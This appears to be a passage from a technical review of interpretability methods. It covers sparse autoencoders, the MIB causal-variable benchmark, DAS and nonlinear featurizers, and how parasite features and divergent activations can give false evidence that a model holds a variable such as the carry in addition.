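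$$\Big\|x_m-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x_m)\,D_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $D_i$ is a dictionary vector and $z_i$ is its coefficient. They prove that an idealised encoder does this if a suitable group exists, the overall reconstruction is good, and every two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k$ is 2, so the vectors must be at least about 70° apart. For a curve in six dimensions, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the limit on similarity is 1/11.

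Real SAEs have the further difficulty that they need at least three vectors to represent a circle around the origin. Their coefficients cannot be negative, so combinations of two vectors cover only the wedge between them.

An SAE with more vectors can instead tile the curve, with each vector active on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues call the result "shattering" when the stretches hardly overlap, and "dilution" when many vectors overlap and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve.

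They first tested this on artificial 128-dimensional data that mixed 48 known shapes, with six variants each of circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, sheets rolled into spirals, helices, discs and line segments. They trained SAEs with 512 dictionary vectors and varied how many could be active on one input. Small groups of vectors reconstructed the shapes best when about four vectors were active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of vectors shared each shape, and when more were active, redundant vectors diluted it.

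In their main experiment, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text and 64 to 256 active vectors per token. They kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, such as days, ages, colours or temperatures, they then added dictionary vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The share of variance explained levelled off only when the number of vectors was well above the number of dimensions the concept occupies, so no SAE design captured the concepts compactly.

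Most SAEs had some vectors for the last digit of a year, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. For weekdays, different vectors dominated around different days. A single dictionary vector therefore covers only a small part of the concept, and Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several earlier complaints about SAEs. For example, steering with one vector pushes an activation off the curve, and two training runs can divide the same curve differently.

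### Whether a mask treats this fairly

Tiling alone does not explain the low MIB scores, because a mask can select any number of vectors, and Mueller and colleagues trained their masks without penalizing size.

Suppose an SAE has exactly one dictionary vector for each day on the idealised weekday circle. The base is Monday and the source is Friday. If the mask includes Monday's vector but not Friday's, the exchange removes Monday and adds nothing, which leaves the activation at the centre of the circle. If the mask includes all seven vectors, the exchange works perfectly for every pair of days, as it does with the plane that DAS would find.

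Larger groups are not a problem in themselves either. MIB's DAS subspaces for city attributes have 512 dimensions in Llama-3.1, while a country spread over 50 dictionary vectors would span at most 50.

Vectors that represent two concepts cause more trouble. Suppose the vector for Monday is also active in sentences about offices. A mask that includes it also copies some of the source's information about offices, but without it the mask cannot transfer Monday properly. Bhalla and colleagues report that such mixed vectors are common enough to make groups hard to recover. If the model keeps the two concepts in separate subspaces, DAS can isolate the day and the SAE cannot, so a lower score is fair because the SAE has merged the two concepts.

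Tiling may put the mask at an unfair disadvantage during training. A vector that is active for only one country affects the training loss only when that country appears in the base or the source, so the mask can't learn to select the vector if the training pairs never include that country. DAS can sometimes place an unseen country correctly because it learns one subspace for all the countries. How much this matters in MIB is unknown, but comparing accuracy on countries that were common in training with accuracy on those that were rare would give some idea.

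### Reconstruction error is a separate loss

Because MIB adds back the base's reconstruction error, an exchange cannot transfer whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Write $e_b$ and $e_s$ for the reconstruction errors of the base and the source. If the mask selects every coefficient, the exchange gives

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_s+(e_b-e_s),$$

which is the source activation with the base's error in place of its own.

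An SAE that explains 85% of the variance still leaves an error whose typical size is 39% of the activation's typical distance from the average. If an SAE reconstructs each day on the weekday circle at only half its proper radius, changing Monday to Wednesday leaves half of Monday's vector in place, even when the mask has selected every relevant vector. The result lies midway between the two days, in exactly Tuesday's direction.

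The multiple-choice results suggest that something other than tiling is lowering the SAE scores. The mask could have matched the whole-activation swap's score, apart from any effect of reconstruction errors, by selecting every coefficient at the layer where the swap did best. The SAE scores were 3 to 12 points lower, so either those errors matter or the mask was badly trained. The colour task has only about 100 training examples, which could explain poor masks there, but the science task has more than 2,000 and shows the same pattern.

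A simple experiment could measure the two losses separately. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes of days and colours most faithfully by projecting activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's dictionary vectors, without using the coefficients. Exchanging that subspace, as in DAS, would transfer everything inside it, including whatever the encoder had failed to reconstruct. If this scored well and exchanging the same group's coefficients scored badly, the group would be the right one and the loss would come from the encoder.

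### Methods that return groups, regions or whole curves

To use a group of dictionary vectors, one first has to find it. Engels and colleagues grouped vectors that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because vectors that span a plane may be perpendicular and vectors on distant stretches of a curve may have little in common. They group vectors by when they are active. Let $s_i$ be +1 if vector $i$ is active on an input and −1 if it is not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

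$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each vector is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ gives the direct link between two vectors. $J_{ij}$ is positive for vectors that jointly span a curve, because they tend to be active together, and negative for vectors that tile a curve, because they exclude one another. Either sign is evidence that two vectors belong to the same group.

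Of five similarity measures compared, the Ising links and a simpler measure of joint activity separated colours, days and temperatures most cleanly, while similarity of direction did not separate them. The test used only three vectors for each of the three concepts. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still describe grouping after training as an unreliable workaround. They steered the model between average activations but did not run interchange interventions on the groups, so it is unknown whether the groups would do better than a trained mask in MIB.

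Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did test a method built around local geometry. They divide activation space into regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and a small subspace $W_k$ for variation around it. An activation is then approximately

$$x\approx\sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k+W_k\hat z_k(x)\big),$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to region $k$, and $\hat z_k(x)$ is its position within the region. As in an SAE, the coefficients depend nonlinearly on the activation, but the reconstruction is a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

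They selected coefficients with the same kind of mask that Mueller and colleagues used for SAEs. The table compares their accuracies with the baselines they report.

| Variable | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
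| Language, Llama-3.1 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |

Regions beat SAE features on all six variables, so a method that uses a mask over separate parts can still score well. Regions match DAS only on continent, and their half-point lead over it in Llama-3.1 is doubtful because DAS scores 83% there in MIB's table.

In Gemma-2, using only the centres worked as well on cities as the full method, with 86% on continent, 64% on language and 59% on country. Changing a continent therefore mostly meant subtracting one region's centre and adding another's. For the position of the correct option, using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39%, so that variable depends on differences within regions.

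These results do not yet show that regions describe activations better than SAEs do. Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to MIB's training prompts but used existing SAEs, so some of the regions' lead may come from the difference in training data. They also report results on the validation set, which MIB provides for tuning methods. A fairer comparison would train an SAE on the same prompts and score both methods on the private test set.

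This kind of method can also split a concept across several regions, and the mask then has to select more than one. Shafran and colleagues checked 670 regions and found that 61% had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

MIB could score a method that returns a whole curve if the method supplied a way to rewrite activations and undo the rewriting. Let $u(h)$ be the nearest position on the curve to an activation $h$, and let $s(u)$ be the point at that position. The featurizer can store the position and the remainder, $h-s(u(h))$. Adding the two parts back together recovers $h$ exactly, and exchanging only the position gives

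$$h_{\text{new}}=s(u_s)+h_b-s(u_b).$$

MIB accepts code for nonlinear featurizers, but the variables in its causal track are categories, such as countries and answer letters, or have only a handful of values. None of MIB's variables is a date, a count or a latitude, so a featurizer that finds the correct curve would have little chance to score higher than one that finds the correct subspace.

Some methods would need additional parts before the benchmark could score them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compresses activations to 50 dimensions with a nonlinear method, looks for dense clusters, and gives each token a degree of membership in each cluster. Those memberships do not determine an activation, so an exchange would require a separately trained inverse. The benchmark would also need a rule for tokens outside every cluster, since the median share of tokens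 that fell into any cluster was 45%. Specht and colleagues use the clusters to compare models and layers, which requires neither the inverse nor the rule.

Modell's probing method would be easier to enter in the benchmark, because the directions of its linear readout span a subspace that one could exchange as in DAS. Shafran and colleagues also cite Tiblias and colleagues (2025), who identified task-relevant curved features and measured their causal effects. Shafran and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind either need an objective for each concept or task, or do not give one shared description of the whole activation space.

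### The carry digit

The table gives the accuracy of MIB's baselines on the carry in two-digit addition, again at the best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 | 65 |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 43 | 58 |
| Mask on principal components | 44 | 56 |
| Mask on SAE features | 44 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 35 | 45 |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance and the Llama-3.1 results as faint signs of success. They suspect tokenization explains the difference, since Llama-3.1 uses one token for a two-digit number while Gemma-2 uses one for each digit.

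Even the 65% is weak evidence, because of how the test pairs are built. Half are random and half are chosen to change the carry. One of the chosen pairs has 17+75 as its base and 11+71 as its source. Without the carry, the base's answer of 92 would become 82, which is also the source's answer, so a method that copied the source's answer would pass on this pair. If the other chosen pairs are similar, copying would score nearly 100% on that half and close to zero on the random half, for an average of about 50%. Swapping the whole activation reached 45%.

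Mueller and colleagues suggest that scores may be low because the models have no carry variable, or because they store it nonlinearly, for instance in the onion form found in small recurrent networks. The second explanation holds only if the carry shares its dimensions with something else, because a linear exchange would transfer the carry if it had a subspace to itself.

Other experiments suggest that Llama-3.1-8B, at least, has no carry variable. Adding on circles does not require one. Feucht and colleagues also found that this model holds the finished sum just after the MLP in layer 18. The sum does not determine whether there was a carry, since 17+25 and 30+12 both make 42 but only the first involves a carry. After that layer, no featurizer could recover the carry unless some trace of the original numbers remained.

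Pairs with the same sum but different carries would make a useful test. With 17+25 as the base and 30+12 as the source, removing the carry should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. If the model stores only the sum at the chosen location, exchanging any part of the activation leaves the answer at 42. MIB's random pairs rarely test this, because two randomly chosen sums usually differ.

A nonlinear featurizer might pass even this test in a model without a carry variable. Suppose the activation holds the two numbers as well as their sum. The featurizer could work out from the ones digits whether each prompt has a carry, then move the base's sum up or down by ten if only one prompt does. On the number helix, this would turn the circle of period 100 by 36° and shift the position along the line, while leaving the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 unchanged. The model would then give every answer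 that the carry algorithm predicts, even though the featurizer computed the carry itself. A high score from such a method would therefore not show whether the model has a carry variable.

### Two entries that add nonlinear layers to DAS

The 2025 shared task drew one team to MIB's causal variable track. Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two extensions of DAS, which Arad and colleagues describe in their account of the results. The fuller entry, called "nonlinear", passes the features through a small network with learned weights $W_u$ and $W_d$:

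$$\mathbf h=\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\mathbf x),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\tanh(W_d\mathbf h)$$

GeLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive numbers and brings negative ones close to zero, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The simpler entry, "orthogonal", omits the small network and applies only the tanh.

The table gives the results on Llama-3.1, with the average over all layers followed by the best layer in brackets.

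| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no result |
| Answer letter | 94 (100) | no result | 95 (100) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | no result | 81 (94) |

Both entries improved on DAS for all three city attributes, with the largest gain on country. The averages rose by 8 to 12 points, so the gains do not depend on a single layer. On the smaller Qwen-2.5, they raised the best score for the answer letter from 95% to 98%, while DAS already scored 100% for position.

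The two entries scored almost the same on cities, so the extra network seems to add little there. On the carry, the simpler entry did no better than DAS, and the fuller entry has no reported result, although the carry is the variable Mueller and colleagues suspected of being stored nonlinearly.

### What could explain the gains

Arad and colleagues attribute the gains to nonlinear features, but they say the fuller entry uses its small network only during training. If the network is absent when the benchmark runs, it can help only by leading training to a better featurizer. They do not say whether the tanh remains.

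Even if it does remain, a tanh on its own gives an exchange no new ability. Suppose the featurizer rotates the activation with the matrix $Q$ and applies tanh to each coordinate separately, and the inverse undoes both steps:

$$F(h)=\tanh(Q^\top h),\qquad F^{-1}(y)=Q\,\mathrm{arctanh}(y)$$

If the source's third coordinate is 0.7, the featurizer's tanh turns it into about 0.604. The exchange copies that value into the base, and the inverse turns it back into 0.7, which plain DAS would have copied directly. Any invertible function that acts on one coordinate at a time cancels out in the same way, so this featurizer makes exactly the same exchanges as a linear one.

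The result would differ if the inverse did not undo the tanh exactly. This could happen when an activation has large coordinates, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the tanh of 10 to 1, and the inverse cannot recover the 10. The inverse would then distort the activation, even in coordinates that the exchange was supposed to leave unchanged. Any gain would come partly from this distortion, and the method would no longer meet MIB's requirement that the featurizer be invertible.

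Better training of a linear subspace is therefore a plausible explanation for at least the simpler entry. Mueller and colleagues trained their DAS baseline for city attributes on one pass through about 30,000 examples, and acknowledge that they did not search thoroughly for the best settings. The tanh might help by preventing a few very large coordinates from dominating the training. If better training is the explanation, the entries show that MIB's published DAS scores understate what a linear subspace can do, and would not be evidence that country is stored nonlinearly.

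Two more runs would help determine whether the encoding is nonlinear. The first would remove the nonlinear parts after training and exchange the learned subspace as in plain DAS. The second would retrain plain DAS with the same number of examples, dimensions and training steps as the entries. If the encoding is nonlinear, the entries' gain would disappear when the nonlinear parts are removed, but they would still outperform the retrained DAS.

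The gain on country is also weaker evidence of separation than it appears. Half of MIB's test prompts ask for the country, and the other half ask for the continent or the language. Suppose continent and language prompts are equally common, and a subspace always changes the language along with the country but leaves the continent alone. It would be right on all the country prompts and half of the others, scoring 75%. It would score somewhat higher if the two cities sometimes shared a language, so the entries' 78 to 79% is compatible with exchanging country and language together almost every time.

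Separate scores would show whether this happens. *PLOT* (2026) criticises earlier work, including MIB, for averaging over pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should stay the same. If the answer should stay the same in many of the test pairs, a method that found nothing could still have a high average. *PLOT* reports the two kinds of pair separately for each variable, as RAVEL does with Cause and Iso. For the country attribute, it would also help to report language and continent questions separately.

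Arad and colleagues are cautious about the fuller entry for a different reason. They want more controls to check that the model itself contains the variable, because very flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues.

For the same reason, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in their later work on MIB, *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, kept to linear maps, because nonlinear ones weaken what a successful result can show. They instead changed the source of the training targets. The experimenter supplies the possible answers and a rule for how an exchange should change them, and the method reads the target probabilities from the unmodified model. For the position of the correct option, the possible answers are the four answer letters in prompt order, so no one has to specify which is correct. They report that this performs on par with supervised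 alignment on MIB given the same data and training budget. For the carry, however, the experimenter still has to supply the two possible sums, with and without a carry, which requires solving the addition first.

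## Why a high score from a flexible featurizer may prove little

A nonlinear featurizer could pass MIB's carry test by computing the carry itself, even if the model has no carry variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this problem is general. If a featurizer can be any invertible map, then under fairly mild assumptions some featurizer aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task. This is the main argument for keeping featurizers linear. However, a linear featurizer would miss a variable stored like the onion representations in small recurrent networks, and it can still produce false positives.

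### A featurizer that looks up the answers

The theorem rests on five assumptions.

- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
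- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt. The paper proves that the second holds for transformers with random weights if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models because there may be tokens that no activation can produce, but earlier work found that this is rare.

The proof constructs the featurizer. Here is a simplified version for one variable in one layer. The variable is the carry in two-digit addition, the base input is "17+25=" and the source input is "30+47=".

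1. Number the inputs, so that the base is, say, input 1 and the source is input 2. The featurizer gives each activation coordinates that all equal its input's number. With two coordinates, the base becomes (1, 1) and the source becomes (2, 2).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for the carry. This is legitimate because the input's number determines whether its sum has a carry.
3. Exchanging the first coordinate turns the base into (2, 1), which is not the position of any input.
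4. The pair (2, 1) identifies both prompts, so it determines the algorithm's answer. The source has no carry, so the answer is 32.
5. Since no input occupies (2, 1), the inverse can send it to any unused activation. Choose one that makes the network output 32.

Such an activation is always available. A slight change to an activation does not change the network's answer, so a continuous region of activations produces each answer, and the inputs and their pairs use up only countably many points in that region.

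The result is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs. With different entries in step 5, a different algorithm would get a perfect score. RAVEL and MIB exchange only values that come from real inputs, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the theorem covers exactly those exchanges. A linear featurizer has much less freedom, since the same matrix has to produce the edited activation for every pair.

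The last assumption matters mainly when the base and source are the same input. An exchange then changes nothing, whatever the featurizer, so the network gives its own answer, and a network that cannot do the task would fail. But test pairs rarely repeat an input, and for all other pairs the featurizer can supply the answer. We would therefore expect flexible featurizers to score well even on networks that cannot do the task.

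### Networks that cannot do the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* confirms this with experiments that compare three kinds of featurizer: the original neurons, a rotation as in DAS, and a reversible residual network (RevNet). A RevNet is a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, and adding layers makes it more flexible.

In one task, a small network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation (both equal or both unequal). Rotations could locate the two equalities in the earlier layers, but did much worse in the third. A ten-layer RevNet had close to perfect accuracy in all three layers. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible RevNet scored over 80%.

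Flexible featurizers also removed the difference in scores between rival algorithms. In another task, the network computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. One algorithm follows this formula and the other computes the equivalent "Q and (P or R)". Rotations scored higher for the second algorithm, and in later layers their accuracy for the first approached chance level, 50%. The RevNet scored almost perfectly for both.

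RevNets did fail, though, on a third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object and compares it with the second only at the end. Accuracy stayed around 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect featurizer should exist. The RevNet got over 99% of its training examples right when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, so the full set was probably too large for it to fit. A low score from a flexible featurizer is therefore also ambiguous, since the featurizer may have been too small or badly trained.

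The experiments on language models used Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The experimenters exchanged half of the featurizer's coordinates at the middle layer.

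Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But a RevNet aligned the algorithm with untrained models of all four sizes at 100% accuracy. It could also align the algorithm with the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately.

Simpler featurizers became more accurate as the model trained. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every stage, including well before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

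This pattern suggests that the rotations' scores reflected something the model had learned, while the eight-layer RevNet's scores mostly reflected its own abilities. The researchers share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of it.

The nonlinear representation dilemma is that linear featurizers may miss a variable, but once nonlinear ones are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility a given accuracy justifies.

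### New sentences but not new names

The theorem does not explain why these featurizers worked on the test data. A lookup table is useless for pairs it doesn't contain, but the experimenters measured accuracy on sentences that did not appear in training, so the RevNet must have learned something more general than a lookup table.

This seems to be largely because the test sentences, though new, reused names from the training sentences. When the experimenters used separate sets of names for training and testing, the RevNet failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. It still scored 100% on the fully trained version, where a rotation also did reasonably well.

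An untrained model's activations still depend on which names occur and in what order. After a million training exchanges, a RevNet can probably recognise the pattern for familiar names, but it cannot do so for new ones, because random weights give different names no common feature that would reveal the pattern. A trained model seems to represent the pattern in the same way for familiar and new names.

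The test with new names is therefore much more informative than the original one, but it still does not prove that the trained model uses the algorithm's variable. The RevNet could have built that variable from other information that also carries over to new names, such as separate records of who was mentioned first and who is giving.

### How a linear featurizer can link gender to verb number

Linear featurizers can also create a connection that the model lacks. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a model uses a singular verb after "The man next to the counter" and a plural verb after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model does this, so an intervention test should reject the hypothesis.

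If one direction in a model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, we can add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input. But a featurizer can choose a direction at 45° to both the gender neuron and the number direction. Swapping the component along this direction between two inputs then turns a difference in gender into a change of verb.

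For example, suppose the activation has coordinates (gender, number), and the model writes a singular verb when the number coordinate is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. Let "man" be (−3, −1) and "woman" be (3, −1), so they differ by 6 in gender and have the same number. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, an exchange along the 45° direction adds 3 to each coordinate of the base. The result is (0, 2), so the model writes "are" even though both subjects are singular.

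Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It links two directions that the model does not connect, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. In real models this does not require an extra neuron, because they already represent gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, which is hard to define precisely for a neural network. Sutter and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which they think should generally be enough. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the directions don't interact in the model's computation, so moving along one doesn't change the effect of the other.

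### When rotations are vulnerable

The example works only because the two genders are far apart. If "man" were (−1, −1) and "woman" (1, −1), the same exchange would give (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. A more general linear map can overcome this. When it exchanges one coordinate, the result is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w,\qquad r\cdot w=1,$$

where $r$ is the direction from which it reads the difference and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the change. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. A general linear map can use $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1.5)$, which reads only gender and amplifies its effect on number. The base then moves from (−1, −1) to (1, 2), well inside the plural region.

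Sutter and colleagues prove when this is possible. Centre both directions at zero and define five distances.

- Along the separating direction, every input is more than $d$ from zero, with one class on each side.
- The largest difference within a class along that direction is $s$.
- Along the steering direction, no input is more than $m$ from zero.
- The output is certain to take one form beyond $t$ and the other beyond $-t$.
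- Every input is at least $g$ away from these two thresholds.

Suppose that an exchange moves the activation $c$ units along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating direction. It has to satisfy

$$2dc>m+t\qquad\text{and}\qquad sc<g.$$

The first condition ensures that an exchange between classes always moves the activation far enough. The second ensures that an exchange within a class never changes the output. A suitable $c$ exists whenever $(m+t)/2d<g/s$. By the theorem, an invertible linear map can then produce such a $c$ as long as the two directions are not parallel, even if the model doesn't connect them in any way.

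For rotations, the paper proves a similar result under the stricter conditions $d>m+t$ and $s+s'<2g$, where $s'$ is the largest difference within a class along the steering direction. The first condition is stricter because a rotation cannot amplify. If the two directions are perpendicular, $c$ is at most one half, however many dimensions the rotation exchanges. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps but can still find parasites when the classes are far enough apart.

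An exchange within a class leaves the model's answer unchanged, so that answer matches the proposed algorithm's only if the two already agreed. They do for the carry, because the model adds correctly, but not for the gender example, where the model writes "is" after "the woman" too. The experiments on that example therefore used the model's unchanged answer as the training target for exchanges within a class.

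### Parasites in trained models

Sutter and colleagues compared a one-dimensional rotation with a slightly more flexible featurizer, which rotates and then applies a general linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. They then exchanged one of those two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the added map made the link from gender to verb number considerably stronger, though rotation alone also had some effect. The table gives the best score at any layer for two other models, measured by CausalGym's log odds-ratio.

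| Model | Rotation | Rotation with added linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.5 means the exchange makes the intended verb form about 12 times as likely, relative to the other. For comparison, the more flexible featurizer scored 4.3 on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation found the parasite as easily as the more flexible featurizer did, so the risk applies to ordinary DAS.

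A false result that gender controls verb number is harmless because nobody would believe it. A result about the carry in addition is harder to judge, because a model could plausibly compute the carry. In Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, plain rotations could not align the carry with the model's activations. The more flexible featurizer could, and it worked best at layer 20.

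Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of featurizer for algorithms in which the carry changes the answer by a number other than 10, and its accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when there is a carry, so the featurizer itself must be creating the link to the output. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a carry variable.

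The layout of the two coordinates supports this conclusion. The experimenters moved activations to points across the plane and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only when activations moved along the other diagonal. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

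Removing the two dimensions reduced Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model barely uses the two dimensions, but the test isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has already computed the sum by layer 20. A linear featurizer can still read the carry there, so some trace of it evidently survives, but later layers may not use it. MIB accepts general linear maps, so a similar featurizer might score very well on its carry task and appear to have found the variable that the baselines missed. Sutter and colleagues accept that the model might store a carry variable nonlinearly.

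### The dispute over subspace illusions

Parasite features extend an earlier warning by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) about an "interpretability illusion", which Sutter and colleagues discuss at length. The illusion involves one direction that separates the inputs but does not affect the output, and a second, dormant direction that would affect the output but along which real inputs do not vary. Swapping two inputs' values along an intermediate direction uses their difference along the first direction to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues considered such a subspace unfaithful because it relies on the model's null space, the directions that do not affect later computation.

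In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that using the null space is not in itself a fault, because a genuine variable may lie along a direction that is partly in the null space. Suppose that changing a variable moves an activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The right direction for an exchange is then at 45°, although the change in the first coordinate has no effect.

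This genuine case and the illusion can use the same direction. But real inputs with different values of the genuine variable already differ along the second coordinate, which the next layer uses, whereas inputs in the gender example don't. We can therefore compare how far an exchange moves the activation along the steering direction with how far apart the base and source naturally are along it. If the movement is much larger than the natural difference, the featurizer has probably added something.

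Parasite features can be harder to dismiss than the original illusion because the model may use both directions. For example, it can use gender for pronouns and number for verbs, and real inputs can vary along both. For this reason, Sutter and colleagues regard Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. They consider parasites unfaithful because the two directions are causally unrelated, not because one of them lies in the null space.

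### Activations that no input produces

An exchange can also give the right answer by pushing the model into a state it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compared edited activations with natural ones for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. For all three, edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

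An exchange can be harmless even when it produces an activation that never occurs naturally. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and its size normally depends on another variable. The exchange may combine a size and a value of that variable that never occur together, but if the sign is right, the output is the same as for a natural activation.

A small example from the paper shows when it does matter. An activation has four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, which feed three units. Each unit outputs zero if its formula gives a negative number.

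$$\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\max(0,\;0.75x_1+0.25x_2+0.5x_4-0.5)\\
u_2&=\max(0,\;x_2-0.5)\\
u_3&=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Two real inputs belong to each class. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
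|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the intended answer. But the first works entirely through $u_3$, which is zero for every real input, so we learn nothing from its success about how the network normally recognises A. If we move the activation from this edit to the nearest mixture of the two real A activations, $u_3$ falls to zero and the answer is B again.

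The same edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a strong enough context signal makes the network answer "C". On real inputs, the network never answers "C" when the signal is below 1. After the edit, a signal of 0.75 is enough, so a test that used only weaker signals would miss the problem.

Such a state is a problem if the claim is that the network normally uses the variable, which the localisation benchmarks are meant to test. If the claim is only that an edit controls the answer, an unusual route to that answer may not matter.

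### Comparing with an untrained model

One control is to train the same featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* did this, and the RevNet reached 100% accuracy on untrained models. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a perfect score can come from the featurizer. Anyone submitting a nonlinear featurizer to MIB could run the same comparison.

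However, one can't simply subtract the untrained model's score from the trained model's, because the featurizer itself can contribute a different amount to each. The two smaller Pythia models were easier to align before training than after it, possibly because training had concentrated their activations in a few directions.

The control would probably also miss many parasites, because they exploit directions that the model acquires in training. A better way to detect them is to keep the trained model and test an absurd hypothesis, as Sutter and colleagues did with the carry that adds 7. CausalGym's control with arbitrary outputs works similarly. If a featurizer does as well on the absurd hypothesis as on the serious one, its score is not evidence for either.

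### Testing on unseen entities and tasks

Testing a featurizer on held-out entities, as RAVEL does, would expose one that has memorised pairs. The test with new names shows how much holding out entities can change the results.

A featurizer that links an irrelevant feature to the model's answer can still work on unseen words. Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible featurizer on sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant", followed by a question about the sentiment. Only the adjectives should determine the answer ("positive" or "negative"), but they linked it to the topic (entertainment or food). On sentences with new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic multiplied the probability of the intended answer, relative to the other, by about 37. This is unsurprising, since the model presumably represents "breakfast" and "dinner" in similar ways. A featurizer that separates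 the topics for one set of words will therefore separate them for another.

Testing on a different task is more demanding if the competing explanations predict different answers on that task, as they did in Feucht and colleagues' exchanges between calendar questions and addition.

### Charging for complexity

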